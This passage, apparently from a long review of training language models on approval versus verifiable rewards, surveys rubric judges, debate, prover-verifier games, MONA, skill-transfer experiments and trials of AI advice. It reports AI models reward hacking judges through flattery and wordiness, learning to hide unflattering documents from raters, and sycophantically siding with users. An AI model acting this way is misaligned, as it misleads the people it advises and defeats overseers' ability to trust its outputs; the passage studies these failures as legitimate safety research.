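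Mahmoud and colleagues think the content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90 per cent of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could be misleading or long-winded. The evidence is a correlation, and the study did not test whether rebalancing the weights would help. An earlier result from Gunjal and colleagues suggests that rebalancing may be difficult. Removing the criteria against common mistakes left their model's score unchanged at 37.2 per cent, possibly because the models that wrote those criteria could not anticipate the mistakes that mattered.

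The panel's verdict without rubrics is also a form of approval, and nobody followed any patients to see which answers helped them more. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures gaming similarly, by comparing the training judge with a stronger judge from a different family of models, and it warns that the stronger judge is not ground truth. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly avoids this problem by planting known biases in a judge, so researchers can watch a model learn to exploit them. It lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the tricks that work on such judges.

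### Judges that follow written principles

Writing a rubric for every question takes effort, and some standards apply to every answer. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, uses a fixed set of principles for all tasks. For example, a judge model might choose which of two answers better follows the principle that answers should not help people cause harm. Its choices can replace human annotators' choices in the preference formula. People still decide what to approve of, but only once, when they write the principles.

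General principles can miss what matters in a particular case. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic rubric for every question, with criteria such as concision and correctness, and it did worse than rubrics written for each question. Principles can also conflict. One sister could cite honesty and the other kindness to the bereaved, and neither principle determines how much weight the other deserves.

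In their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) nevertheless expect rubrics to be the "enduring bridge between human intentions and machine behavior". They define a rubric as a set of criteria that are independent of one another. Such criteria suit a medical answer with a dose, a warning and a calculation better than they suit a eulogy, where the right amount of honesty depends on how much comfort the rest of the speech gives.

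The criteria a judge applies can also change during training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues had a small model write several stories for the same prompt, and a frozen copy of that model compared them in pairs. A story's score on a criterion was the share of the other stories it beat. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added a new criterion and gave it half the total weight, splitting the other half equally among the older criteria.

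With a fixed rubric, the model's reward rose steadily, but its stories soon stopped improving. With the changing rubric, its stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred them to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time. On one writing benchmark, the model trained with the changing rubric beat the original in 73.9 per cent of comparisons, against 57.5 per cent for the model trained with a fixed rubric. On another, the changing rubric scored 80.9 and the fixed rubric 80.3, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the test.

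### Scores drawn from good examples

A developer who has good answers can try to reward resemblance to them. Jiang and colleagues first have a language model pick out the key points of a reference answer and the words that express them. Software then looks for those words in the new answer and scores each key point by

length of the longest shared sequence ÷ length of the longer list

Suppose a reference answer to the engineer contains the keywords *savings, runway, contract, notice*, and a model's answer contains *savings, notice, contract*. The longest sequence of keywords that both lists share in the same order has two words, so the score is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. If the answer mentioned the contract before the notice period, the score would be 0.75. A second part of the reward comes from small programs that check features such as length and formatting.

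On five benchmarks of open-ended instructions, a model with three billion parameters averaged 31.1 after training with the keyword method. Training with a reward model gave 28.8, and training with a rubric judge gave 28.3. Imitating ten times as many reference answers gave 30.5. The keyword method also takes little compute, because it runs no judge model during training.

The keyword score has the form of a verifier, but it depends on someone's judgment that the reference answers are worth resembling. Jiang and colleagues used reference answers from GPT-4o-mini, so their results do not show how the method would work with expert writing. The score is also a poor check on advice, because an answer that told the engineer to ignore her savings, the company's runway, her contract and her notice period would get full marks for content.

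Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, instead align the rubric itself with human experts and then train on it, which they found improved a model's writing. The experts shape the standard, but the model remains free to write something unlike any of their examples.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

The hope for better judges rests on the old observation that many people who couldn't write a good novel can recognise one. Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation, particularly in alignment research. If that is true, people can judge a system's research, and so train it, even when it does better research than they do. AI assistants could help with the judging, and because their help should be even easier to judge, the process could repeat.

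Motwani and colleagues turned the observation into a measurement. Let G be the average quality of one story by a model, and V(N) the average quality of the story that the same model picks as the best of N attempts. A gap exists if

V(N) − G > 0

They found a gap for two small models, and it grew with the number of attempts and the size of the model. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, assessed the quality, so the measurement shows that a small model's choices agree with a large one's. The human readers preferred the trained model's stories, which is better evidence that judging can be easier than producing, at least for short fiction.

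Leike's former team at OpenAI trained a model to point out bugs in code, using examples in which people had planted them. This critic missed far fewer bugs than ordinary ChatGPT. The team then tested whether its comments helped human reviewers tell correct programs from incorrect ones without running the code. Leike called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'": reviewers with the critic did better on average, but the difference could have been noise.

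In a second experiment, a small model stood in for a human judge. The small model learned from correct labels and then labelled new examples, sometimes wrongly, and a larger model trained on those labels. The larger model often outperformed the small one on standard language tasks, but barely outperformed it at predicting which answers people prefer. Leike takes this as some evidence that training on human approval will stop scaling once models surpass their raters, although he notes that people differ from small models. He said in July 2024 that human raters could still usually recognise a good answer.

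Judging is easiest when the answer contains everything the judge needs. Anyone can check whether eleven hexagons fit inside a larger one by looking at the drawing. The flaw in the engineer's advice lay in forged invoices. To find it, a judge would have had to investigate the company, which is most of the work of giving good advice. Checking a research proposal may also require doing the research.

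People also contribute more than judgments of finished work. Li and colleagues asked an AI agent to design tests for other AI research agents, with model judges checking the quality of each test. A good test is hard even for strong models. Without human help, the agent's best test was so easy that a model from the same company scored 90 out of 100. When a person gave the aim in one sentence, for a test of peer-review skills, the score was 84.4. With a detailed specification and hand-picked sources, it fell to 43.5. The comparison is rough because the unaided agent chose its own subject, in a single run. But most of the benefit came from people deciding in detail what to build, before there was anything to judge.

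### Debate and answers that are easy to check

If judges can't find the flaws in an answer, an opponent may find them. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Because only one model can win, each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. The researchers hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to attack. The digit experiment that twelve models tried to reproduce was an early test of the idea.

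In the engineer's case, one model could argue that she should join the startup and the other that she should stay. Neither has seen evidence of forgery, so neither can reveal it. But the model arguing for caution could point out that the audit relied on invoices that nobody had confirmed with the customers. The judge might then approve only advice to confirm the invoices first. Debate can thus help the judge make better use of the available evidence, and sometimes show which evidence is missing. But it also rewards persuasiveness, and a judge who is swayed by confidence will train both models to sound confident.

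Leike describes a related game that trains models to write answers people can check. An honest model tries to solve school mathematics problems, and a sneaky model tries to write wrong solutions that look right. A small model tries to tell which solutions are correct. Unlike debaters, the honest and sneaky models never reply to each other, and each keeps its role throughout, so it can develop a strategy for that role.

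As this training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem became better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. When the team rewarded a model only for correct answers, people became worse at it because the solutions were harder to follow. But the model trained to write checkable solutions solved fewer problems than it could have. Leike suspects it was a mistake to make the model reason in the same text it showed the checker, and suggests letting it think privately first and then write a clear solution.

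The game also needed known answers to the mathematics problems. Anyone using it for career advice would have to hope that the habit of writing clearly carries over from tasks with known answers.

### Turning writing into a guessing game

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, propose a way to create an answer key for writing. They call the general method reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards, or RLSVR, and their version of it is a game that works like this:

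1. Five copies of a model receive a text to summarise, but one of them, the spy, gets a version with a fifth of the text hidden.
2. All five write a summary.
3. Each copy reads all the summaries and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote.
4. A voter earns 1 for identifying the spy and 0 otherwise.
5. Writers lose reward when others suspect them.

The software chose the spy, so it can check every vote against a fact. The writers' scores depend on the votes. If m is the number of votes a writer receives and m̄ is the average for the four writers with the full text, the simplest version of the reward is

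spy: −(m_spy − m̄)

other writers: (m_spy − m̄) ÷ 4 − (m − m̄)

Suppose the spy gets three votes and one of the other writers gets two. Then m̄ is 0.5, and the spy's reward is −2.5. The wrongly suspected writer gets −0.875, and the remaining three get 1.125 each. The rewards add up to zero, so one writer's reward can rise only if another's falls.

In a blind comparison, ten doctoral students preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 80 per cent of the time on one set of prompts and 85 per cent on another. When models judged the comparisons, the trained model performed about as well as one trained with rubrics and GPT-4o as judge, which had cost about $900 in extra judging.

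The method still uses judges, although Wang and colleagues present it as an alternative to them. Writers earn rewards by looking good to the voters, and Wang and colleagues call these scores "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors". Only the voters' rewards come directly from a fact, the identity of the spy. The game therefore adds a factual test that the voters must keep passing. That test seems to matter, because when Wang and colleagues stopped training the voters, performance on a mathematics benchmark stalled at 72.3 per cent, compared with 79.5 per cent in the full game.

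The game tests for missing information, which is different from testing for quality. Suppose the copies write the father's eulogy from notes about his life, and the notes about his drinking are hidden from the spy. A copy that has read all the notes and tactfully leaves out the drinking will look like the spy and lose reward. The game would therefore train the model to mention the drinking, which would in effect settle the sisters' disagreement by accident.

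### Approving each step in advance

The methods so far use approval as a substitute for missing facts. Christiano, who also co-proposed debate, gave a reason to prefer approval even when a final outcome is available. He suggested building approval-directed agents, which take the action their overseer would rate most highly after careful thought. Such an agent does not pursue a distant goal of its own, so it gains nothing from a shortcut unless the overseer would approve of it.

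*MONA* (2025) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary training on a task with several steps, the model learns to choose each step for its effect on all the rewards that follow:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

Under MONA, training adjusts each step using only

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward for the step and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer looks ahead, and training never passes later rewards back to earlier steps.

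Suppose an adviser model chooses which documents to show a rater, then makes a recommendation, which the rater scores. The recommendation scores 0.9 if the model shows only flattering documents and 0.7 if it shows everything. Ordinary training credits the choice of documents with this later score, so the model learns to hide the unflattering ones. Under MONA, an overseer who knows what all the documents contain scores the choice itself, perhaps 0.2 for showing only the flattering documents and 0.8 for showing everything. The model then learns to show everything, because the recommendation's score no longer affects how the choice is trained.

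A system promised a reward for making $1 billion, as Byrnes describes, would have a reason to find any way of getting the money that the lawyers and accountants would miss. Under MONA, it has no reason to prepare such a scheme over many steps, because the preparations are rewarded only if the overseer sees their value.

The drawback is that the model can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. For example, the adviser might ask for the startup's delivery records, which would show that the goods on the forged invoices never left the warehouse. If the overseer sees no point in the request and scores it 0.3, training discourages it. With ordinary training on the final outcomes, the model could have learned that such requests lead to better advice. A developer gives up more performance the more a task depends on steps that only experience can justify.

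Better judges would reduce this drawback, and so would a model that could explain why the delivery records matter. But such a model may also be able to make a bad step sound good. *MONA* accepts this tradeoff on the grounds that cheating within a single step is easier to deal with than a scheme spread over many steps.

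## Does skill transfer? What controlled experiments found

The more skill carries over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, the less training has to rely on judges. Transfer is hard to measure because a model trained on mathematics and a model trained on conversation usually differ in both the questions they practised on and how developers scored their answers.

### Varying the questions and the scoring separately

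Yin and colleagues varied the type of question and the scoring method separately. Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion parameters, and used 5,000 questions and the same training procedure. The questions were competition mathematics, a mixture of mostly scientific questions with known answers, or ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Either a verifier or a reward model scored the answers, though only the reward model could score chat.

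The researchers then tested each model on MATH500 and on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 open-ended requests. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of answers that a judge model prefers to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for answer length.

| Training questions | Scored by | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Competition mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Competition mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
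| Mixed subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Mixed subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, although no chat answers were scored during that training. This was 45 per cent of the gain from training on chat, which raised the score to 61.2. On MATH500, chat training came within a point of mathematics training and produced 93 per cent of its gain, although only 4.4 per cent of the chat requests were about mathematics or statistics.

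When only the scoring changed, using a reward model raised AlpacaEval results by only 4.4 points on competition mathematics, compared with 12.7 points on the mixed questions. A reward model has little to score in a competition answer beyond whether it is right, but it can also score how clearly an answer explains an economic question.

Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, another model built from Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained with a verifier on 230,000 mixed questions, 46 times as many, and scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. This is some evidence that variety alone will not make skill transfer. However, these questions have short answers and offer less variety than a thousand simulated workplaces would.

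### What the starting model could already do

Part of the gain from 4.3 to 29.9 probably has little to do with reasoning. A pretrained model often keeps writing after it has answered, as in Lambert's example about the president in 2006. On Arena-Hard, a second open-ended benchmark, a quarter of the starting model's answers ran to the length limit, compared with 3 per cent after mathematics training. A judge is unlikely to prefer an answer that never finishes, so learning to stop could raise the score considerably. The timing fits this explanation, since 22.9 of the 25.6 points came in the first third of training.

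Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger Qwen model and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model already trained to follow instructions. The table shows how many points each kind of training added.

| Starting model | MATH500, after mathematics / chat | AlpacaEval, after mathematics / chat |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, pretrained only | 8.2 / 7.6 | 25.6 / 56.9 |
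| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, pretrained only | 14.0 / 12.6 | 21.4 / 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters, already follows instructions | 3.2 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 14.3 |

Mathematics training seems to improve conversation most in models that can barely hold a conversation. It added only 2.5 points to the Llama model's AlpacaEval score, about a sixth of what chat training added. This comparison is hard to interpret because the Llama model also gained little on mathematics itself, but a further run with the smaller Qwen model gives some support. After the researchers trained the chat-trained version on mathematics with a verifier, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, although its Arena-Hard score rose slightly.

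### Why two studies reached opposite verdicts

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, concluded that skill gained through reinforcement learning often fails to transfer. They compared each of 18 published models with the model it had started from, using 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, code, law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.87 points in the fields a model was trained on and lowered it by 3.19 points in other fields.

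Results varied widely between models. One coding model gained 30.12 points in its own field and lost 23.31 in others, while eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own field. The developers had also used different data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training field.

Hu and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled experiment, training three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 problems each. One copy practised mathematics, another code, and the third questions from other subjects that require background knowledge. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points on mathematics and lost 1.81 on everything else combined. It improved at code but got worse at questions in fields such as law and medicine. The copy trained on other subjects improved at mathematics but got worse at the kind of question it had practised.

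Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone and measured what they call a transferability index. The calculation starts with the relative gain on each benchmark:

(new score − old score) ÷ old score

The index is the average relative gain on a group of other tasks, divided by the average relative gain on mathematics and multiplied by 100. Any value above zero indicates transfer. With reinforcement learning, the index was 79.6 for other reasoning tasks, such as coding and planning, and 29.3 for tasks that need less reasoning, such as following instructions.

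Because the index uses relative gains, a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate it. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182 per cent. The other three benchmarks in that group gained 9, 1 and 14 per cent. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5 instead of 29.3.

The reasoning group has the same problem. The score on ACPBench, a planning benchmark, rose from 10.7 to 65.4, and without that benchmark the index of 79.6 would be about 15. Two other copies of the model, trained to imitate worked solutions, also rose to about 69 on ACPBench. Similar gains from different kinds of training suggest that the starting model often failed to answer in the expected form.

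Low scores also make some of Hu and colleagues' results hard to interpret. A model trained on finance fell from 3.26 to 1.28 per cent on PubMedQA, where the answer to each medical question is yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would have scored far higher than either figure, so the marking software probably could not read many of the answers.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Huan and colleagues mainly compared reinforcement learning with imitation, which did much more damage. On a test of recognising made-up claims, a model trained by imitation fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the one trained with reinforcement learning rose to 40.7. Hu and colleagues compared each model only with its own starting point. Their small model had already learned reasoning from a stronger model's worked examples, so it had less to gain from basic practice at answering questions.

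*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) supports a view between the two. It found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a model's other abilities better than imitation did, but did little to improve them.

### Larger models and more fields

Larger models do not seem to transfer skills better. Hu and colleagues found that, within model families, gains in the training field grew faster with size than gains in other fields.

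Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the mathematics training with 48,000 problems from Huan and colleagues' dataset. They used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's training improved its coding but not all of its other skills.

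To find out why, Cheng and colleagues compared the Qwen model's solutions before and after training. It used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question after training, down from 3.24. On one programming problem, the untrained model used three strategies in 16 attempts, while the trained model used the same one every time.

In a simplified mathematical model, training on one field can eliminate some strategies on a new task, while the remaining ones keep their relative proportions. Suppose an AI asked for career advice compares salaries 50 per cent of the time, asks about the person's aims 30 per cent of the time, and lists general considerations the other 20 per cent, and that only asking about aims works. If mathematics practice eliminates the general lists, the success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38. If it eliminates the questions about aims, the success rate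 falls to zero. The same training can therefore help or harm, depending on what the AI did before and what the new task needs.

The study also provides evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only brings out those a model already has. In mathematics, training usually raised a model's success rate on one attempt but lowered its success rate within 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle that the Qwen model had rarely solved, training raised success on one attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and success within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. So training sometimes extends the range of problems a model can solve.

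*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) avoids much of the problem of untrained starting models because its model, again with four billion parameters, first learned from 14 million example answers. Separate copies then each practised in a single field. Mathematics practice raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, from 42.68 to 58.46, while science practice raised it only to 53.79.

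But skill did not carry over to using software tools. The copies trained on mathematics, code, science or following instructions scored between 49.56 and 50.64 on a test of tool use, compared with 50.05 before training. Practice with tools raised the score to 59.14, and training on all five fields together raised it to 60.74. According to *To Mix or To Merge*, practice in the other four fields did not help because it never involved calling a tool or working over several turns. Advising the engineer would also take several turns if the model had to find out how much she values security.

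Mathematical skill is unusually easy to improve by training on other tasks. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training in any of four fields improved it, while logic and puzzle skills improved mainly with practice on those tasks. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training on the first 1,000 chat requests produced more than half of the MATH500 gain. The strong transfer from chat to mathematics may therefore be due more to how easily mathematics improves than to the chat training, and it doesn't follow that approval training would improve every checkable skill.

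### What a judge model measures

Hu and colleagues and Huan and colleagues used only benchmarks with answers that software can mark, so their studies measured whether skill transfers from one checkable task to another. To measure transfer to open-ended tasks, Yin and colleagues needed a judge model, whose preferences are a form of approval.

The test may have favoured chat training over mathematics training, because the reward model used in chat training and the judge used in the test both score answers by approval. A score of 61.2 shows that the judge liked the model's answers, but not whether they were true or whether anyone who followed them was better off.

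Yin and colleagues checked whether their result depended on their usual judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same benchmark, the mathematics model scored 8.9 and the chat model 21.9, so the chat model still led, but the gap shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0. On Arena-Hard, the chat model also kept its lead after an adjustment for length and formatting. These checks make it less likely that the result comes from one judge's biases or a preference for long answers, but both judges could still share an error, such as overrating answers that sound confident.

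Training can increase approval of a model's writing while making the model less accurate, and a developer who checks only the writing score would miss the loss of accuracy. In an experiment reported in *HARPO* (2026), training with rewards for writing alone raised a model's score on a creative-writing benchmark from 16.95 to 43.35 per cent, but its rate of made-up content on a separate test rose from 7.34 to 24.31 per cent.

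Invention is often welcome in a story but less so in an answer about health, and the same model may have to write both. Motwani and colleagues cite an estimate that 56.4 per cent of real use of language models is open-ended. They include creative writing, advice and explanations in this category. A single approval score can hide very different effects on these tasks.

The closest test of aesthetic transfer is *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), which trained three small models on creative word association and then tested them on a wider range of creative tasks. The largest model improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, though the gains were modest. All three improved at writing stories and understanding humour. The evaluation used Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge, so part of the measured improvement again reflects one model's ratings.

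### Open research questions

The controlled experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Researchers outside the AI laboratories cannot retrain the leading models on one field at a time, but they can see where they succeed and fail.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

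The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. But the reviewers gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other found that a few signals inside a model did not reveal a change in the data, so it argued that no internal signal could. Its reviewer called this inference "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

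The agents also had plenty of criticism from a second copy of the model, which reviewed their drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer of this kind could supply a reward for training. But since both papers deserved rejection, the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

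Another run on the question about tables used GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's agent software and had most of the same failures. The agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best ones properly.

Two research questions are a small sample, and the team plans to test newer models on more papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Their scores are also a form of approval, but they had spent months on the questions, and other experts can check many of their objections. Some members of the core team are known to doubt that AI systems will soon improve themselves uncontrollably, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study's design.

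The study cannot show which kinds of training produced the agents' strengths and weaknesses. Its results do fit the prediction of uneven ability, since a similar agent in earlier work by Kirgis and colleagues had built and released an iPhone app without help. The study also limits what can be inferred from Anthropic's finding that its best model usually suggested a better next step than a researcher who had gone wrong, because choosing one good step is easier than noticing, after two days of work, that the whole approach should be abandoned.

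### Delayed outcomes, missing alternatives and values

None of these experiments measured transfer to tasks with delayed outcomes. Benchmark answers are scored soon after the model writes them, and reviewers judged even the research papers without waiting to see whether other scientists would use the results. Better scores on medical questions suggest that a model knows more medicine, but they are not evidence that patients it advised would be healthier in ten years.

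A developer could easily fill part of this gap by comparing a model's Brier scores before and after mathematics training, on forecasts of events that have already happened but are too recent to be in its training data.

The experiments also provide no evidence about transfer to tasks that depend on counterfactual outcomes. Measuring that transfer would require a randomised trial comparing the model's advice before and after its mathematics training.

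We have more evidence on value-laden tasks because judge models score writing. Training on mathematics can raise the scores of a model's open-ended answers, especially if the model starts with little conversational ability, and training on wordplay can raise the scores of its stories. But we can't tell from these scores whether the writing improved or moved closer to the judge's values. If training on mathematics made a model more willing to mention the father's drinking, one sister would score it higher and the other would score it lower.

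## Does approval track what happens to the person advised?

Personal advice is a hard test for approval ratings because the outcome comes later and no one can observe what would have happened with different advice. Researchers can't tell from ratings alone whether the raters were right. They have to measure approval and outcomes separately, and compare people who were randomly assigned different advice.

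### A trial with 2,302 people

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, the researchers recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the British population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

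In eight of the groups, people discussed their chosen problem with GPT-4o. These groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions called for concrete suggestions, and whether the model could see the person's questionnaire answers. People in the ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o about their hobbies or interests.

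Participants answered questions about depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms and mood before the conversation, immediately afterwards, and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into a single well-being score. About 95 per cent of participants returned for the last session, and there was no sign that dropout differed between groups.

At that session, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. In the control group, which had received suggestions about hobbies, 59.5 per cent said they had followed them. In the first group, giving the model access to personal information raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. People were no more cautious when more was at stake, and more than 60 per cent followed advice that a grading model classed as high-stakes.

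Yet the advice made no lasting difference to average well-being. Immediately after the conversation, the well-being of people who had discussed a problem had fallen by 0.09 points relative to the hobby group. Two to three weeks later, the difference was 0.02 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. Scores of this type usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so any average effect at that point was probably small.

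Luettgau and colleagues also asked participants at the last session whether the advice they followed had made them feel better. The average rating was about the same for personal advice as for hobby advice, which agreed with the well-being scores. People's willingness to follow the advice was 16 percentage points higher for personal advice, even though that advice brought no measurable benefit over talking about hobbies.

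An individual's rating is much harder to interpret than a group average. People who had followed personal advice rated it 1.00 point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, and their well-being had also improved more. The same two differences appeared in the hobby group, where the gap in ratings was 0.98 points, so they aren't good evidence that the personal advice worked and that its followers noticed. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better afterwards.

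### What the trial leaves open

The result does not show that following the advice was useless. Both groups talked to a chatbot, and most people in both groups followed some of its suggestions. Suppose that following any suggestion, whether about a career or a hobby, raises well-being by 0.11 points, which was the difference between followers and non-followers at the last session. Since the groups differed by only 16.1 percentage points in how many people followed advice, the expected difference in their average well-being would be

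0.161 × 0.11 ≈ 0.018

That is well within the trial's margin of error. A third group that had no conversation would have helped test this possibility.

The trial also can't show who gained and who lost. About 6 to 8 per cent of people in each group developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or got reliably worse. The rates were similar across groups, but individual gains and losses can cancel out, as in the earlier table of four people. The personal advice might have pushed some people into depression and kept an equal number out of it.

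Two or three weeks is also a short time. The engineer's startup took eight months to collapse, and advice to have a mole examined may save a life without improving the person's mood that month. The trial tested one conversation with a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so it is weak evidence about newer models or about people who ask for advice every day. A filter replaced potentially harmful messages before participants saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 people would have received at least one. The researchers relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed the advice.

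Longer studies are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using the chatbots intensively or for companionship tended to have lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people. The associations were small, and chatbot use was not randomly assigned, so loneliness may be a cause of heavier use as well as a result. Many of these users also wanted company more than advice.

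### High rankings from people who give advice for a living

Most comparisons of advice measure only approval. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they collected the comment with the most votes, another highly rated comment, and one answer each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Then 161 people in jobs such as teaching, therapy, personal training and human resources judged the four answers without knowing who or what had written them.

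The raters preferred both models' answers to even the top Reddit comment, finding the models' answers clearer, more supportive, better tailored to the person and more likely to work. When Kumar and colleagues asked them to imagine the person following each answer for several months and rank the answers by long-term benefit, the models' lead grew. Nobody followed the answers for that long, so the second ranking is an untested forecast.

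A second study suggests how much such forecasts depend on the question asked. Kumar and colleagues had a language model revise the top Reddit comments and GPT-4o's answers, in some cases using the earlier raters' suggestions, and asked 49 new raters to rank the results. Given the same information about the advice for both rankings, the raters put the Reddit comments that the model had revised without suggestions first for overall quality, but GPT-4o's revised answers first for long-term benefit.

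Length may also have influenced them. In that study, the original Reddit comments averaged 113 words, GPT-4o's answers 191, and the revised comments that ranked first overall 317. A longer answer may contain more good advice or only look more thorough.

GPT-4o wrote both the advice that these raters preferred and the advice that brought no lasting benefit in the British trial. These findings are compatible because an answer can be better than anything on Reddit and still change little, for example if the person already knows that they should go to bed earlier but finds it hard to do. But a developer who saw only the rankings would have reason to think that GPT-4o's advice was improving people's lives. To test that, researchers would have to give some people the Reddit comment and others the model's answer, then follow both groups.

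### Advice that takes the user's side

In other experiments, people gave higher ratings to advice that may have been bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One test, described in the paper's 2025 preprint, used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people recount a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be at fault, but on average the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

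In one of the preprint's experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o. Researchers told the model to treat the behaviour of a random half as reasonable and justified, and that of the rest as unreasonable and unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

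People given the flattering version nevertheless rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Both groups called their version, flattering or critical, fair and objective about equally often. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would make it more flattering, and couldn't rely on users to notice.

However, the experiment compared flattery with criticism and had no balanced adviser. Some people in the critical group may have been right about their quarrels, and they would have had good reason to give a low rating to a model that blamed them. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, but they also did not check whether anyone apologised or any friendship recovered.

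Another experiment partly addresses the first concern. In it, 804 people read about a quarrel posted on Reddit, where readers had found the poster at fault. They imagined themselves as the poster and then read a model's verdict. Those who read a flattering verdict again rated it higher in quality. This experiment had a standard for who was wrong, but the standard was based on a crowd's approval.

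Flattery also seems to make people more likely to act on advice. Luettgau and colleagues found no overall link between sycophancy and following advice, but when they looked at the components of sycophancy separately, people followed advice more often after more flattering conversations. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not vary flattery at random.

### Ratings that change with familiarity

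People's opinion of an adviser may also depend on how often they have used it. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had access to each person's earlier conversations, another's had a summary of the person's answers to a long survey, and a third's had no personal information.

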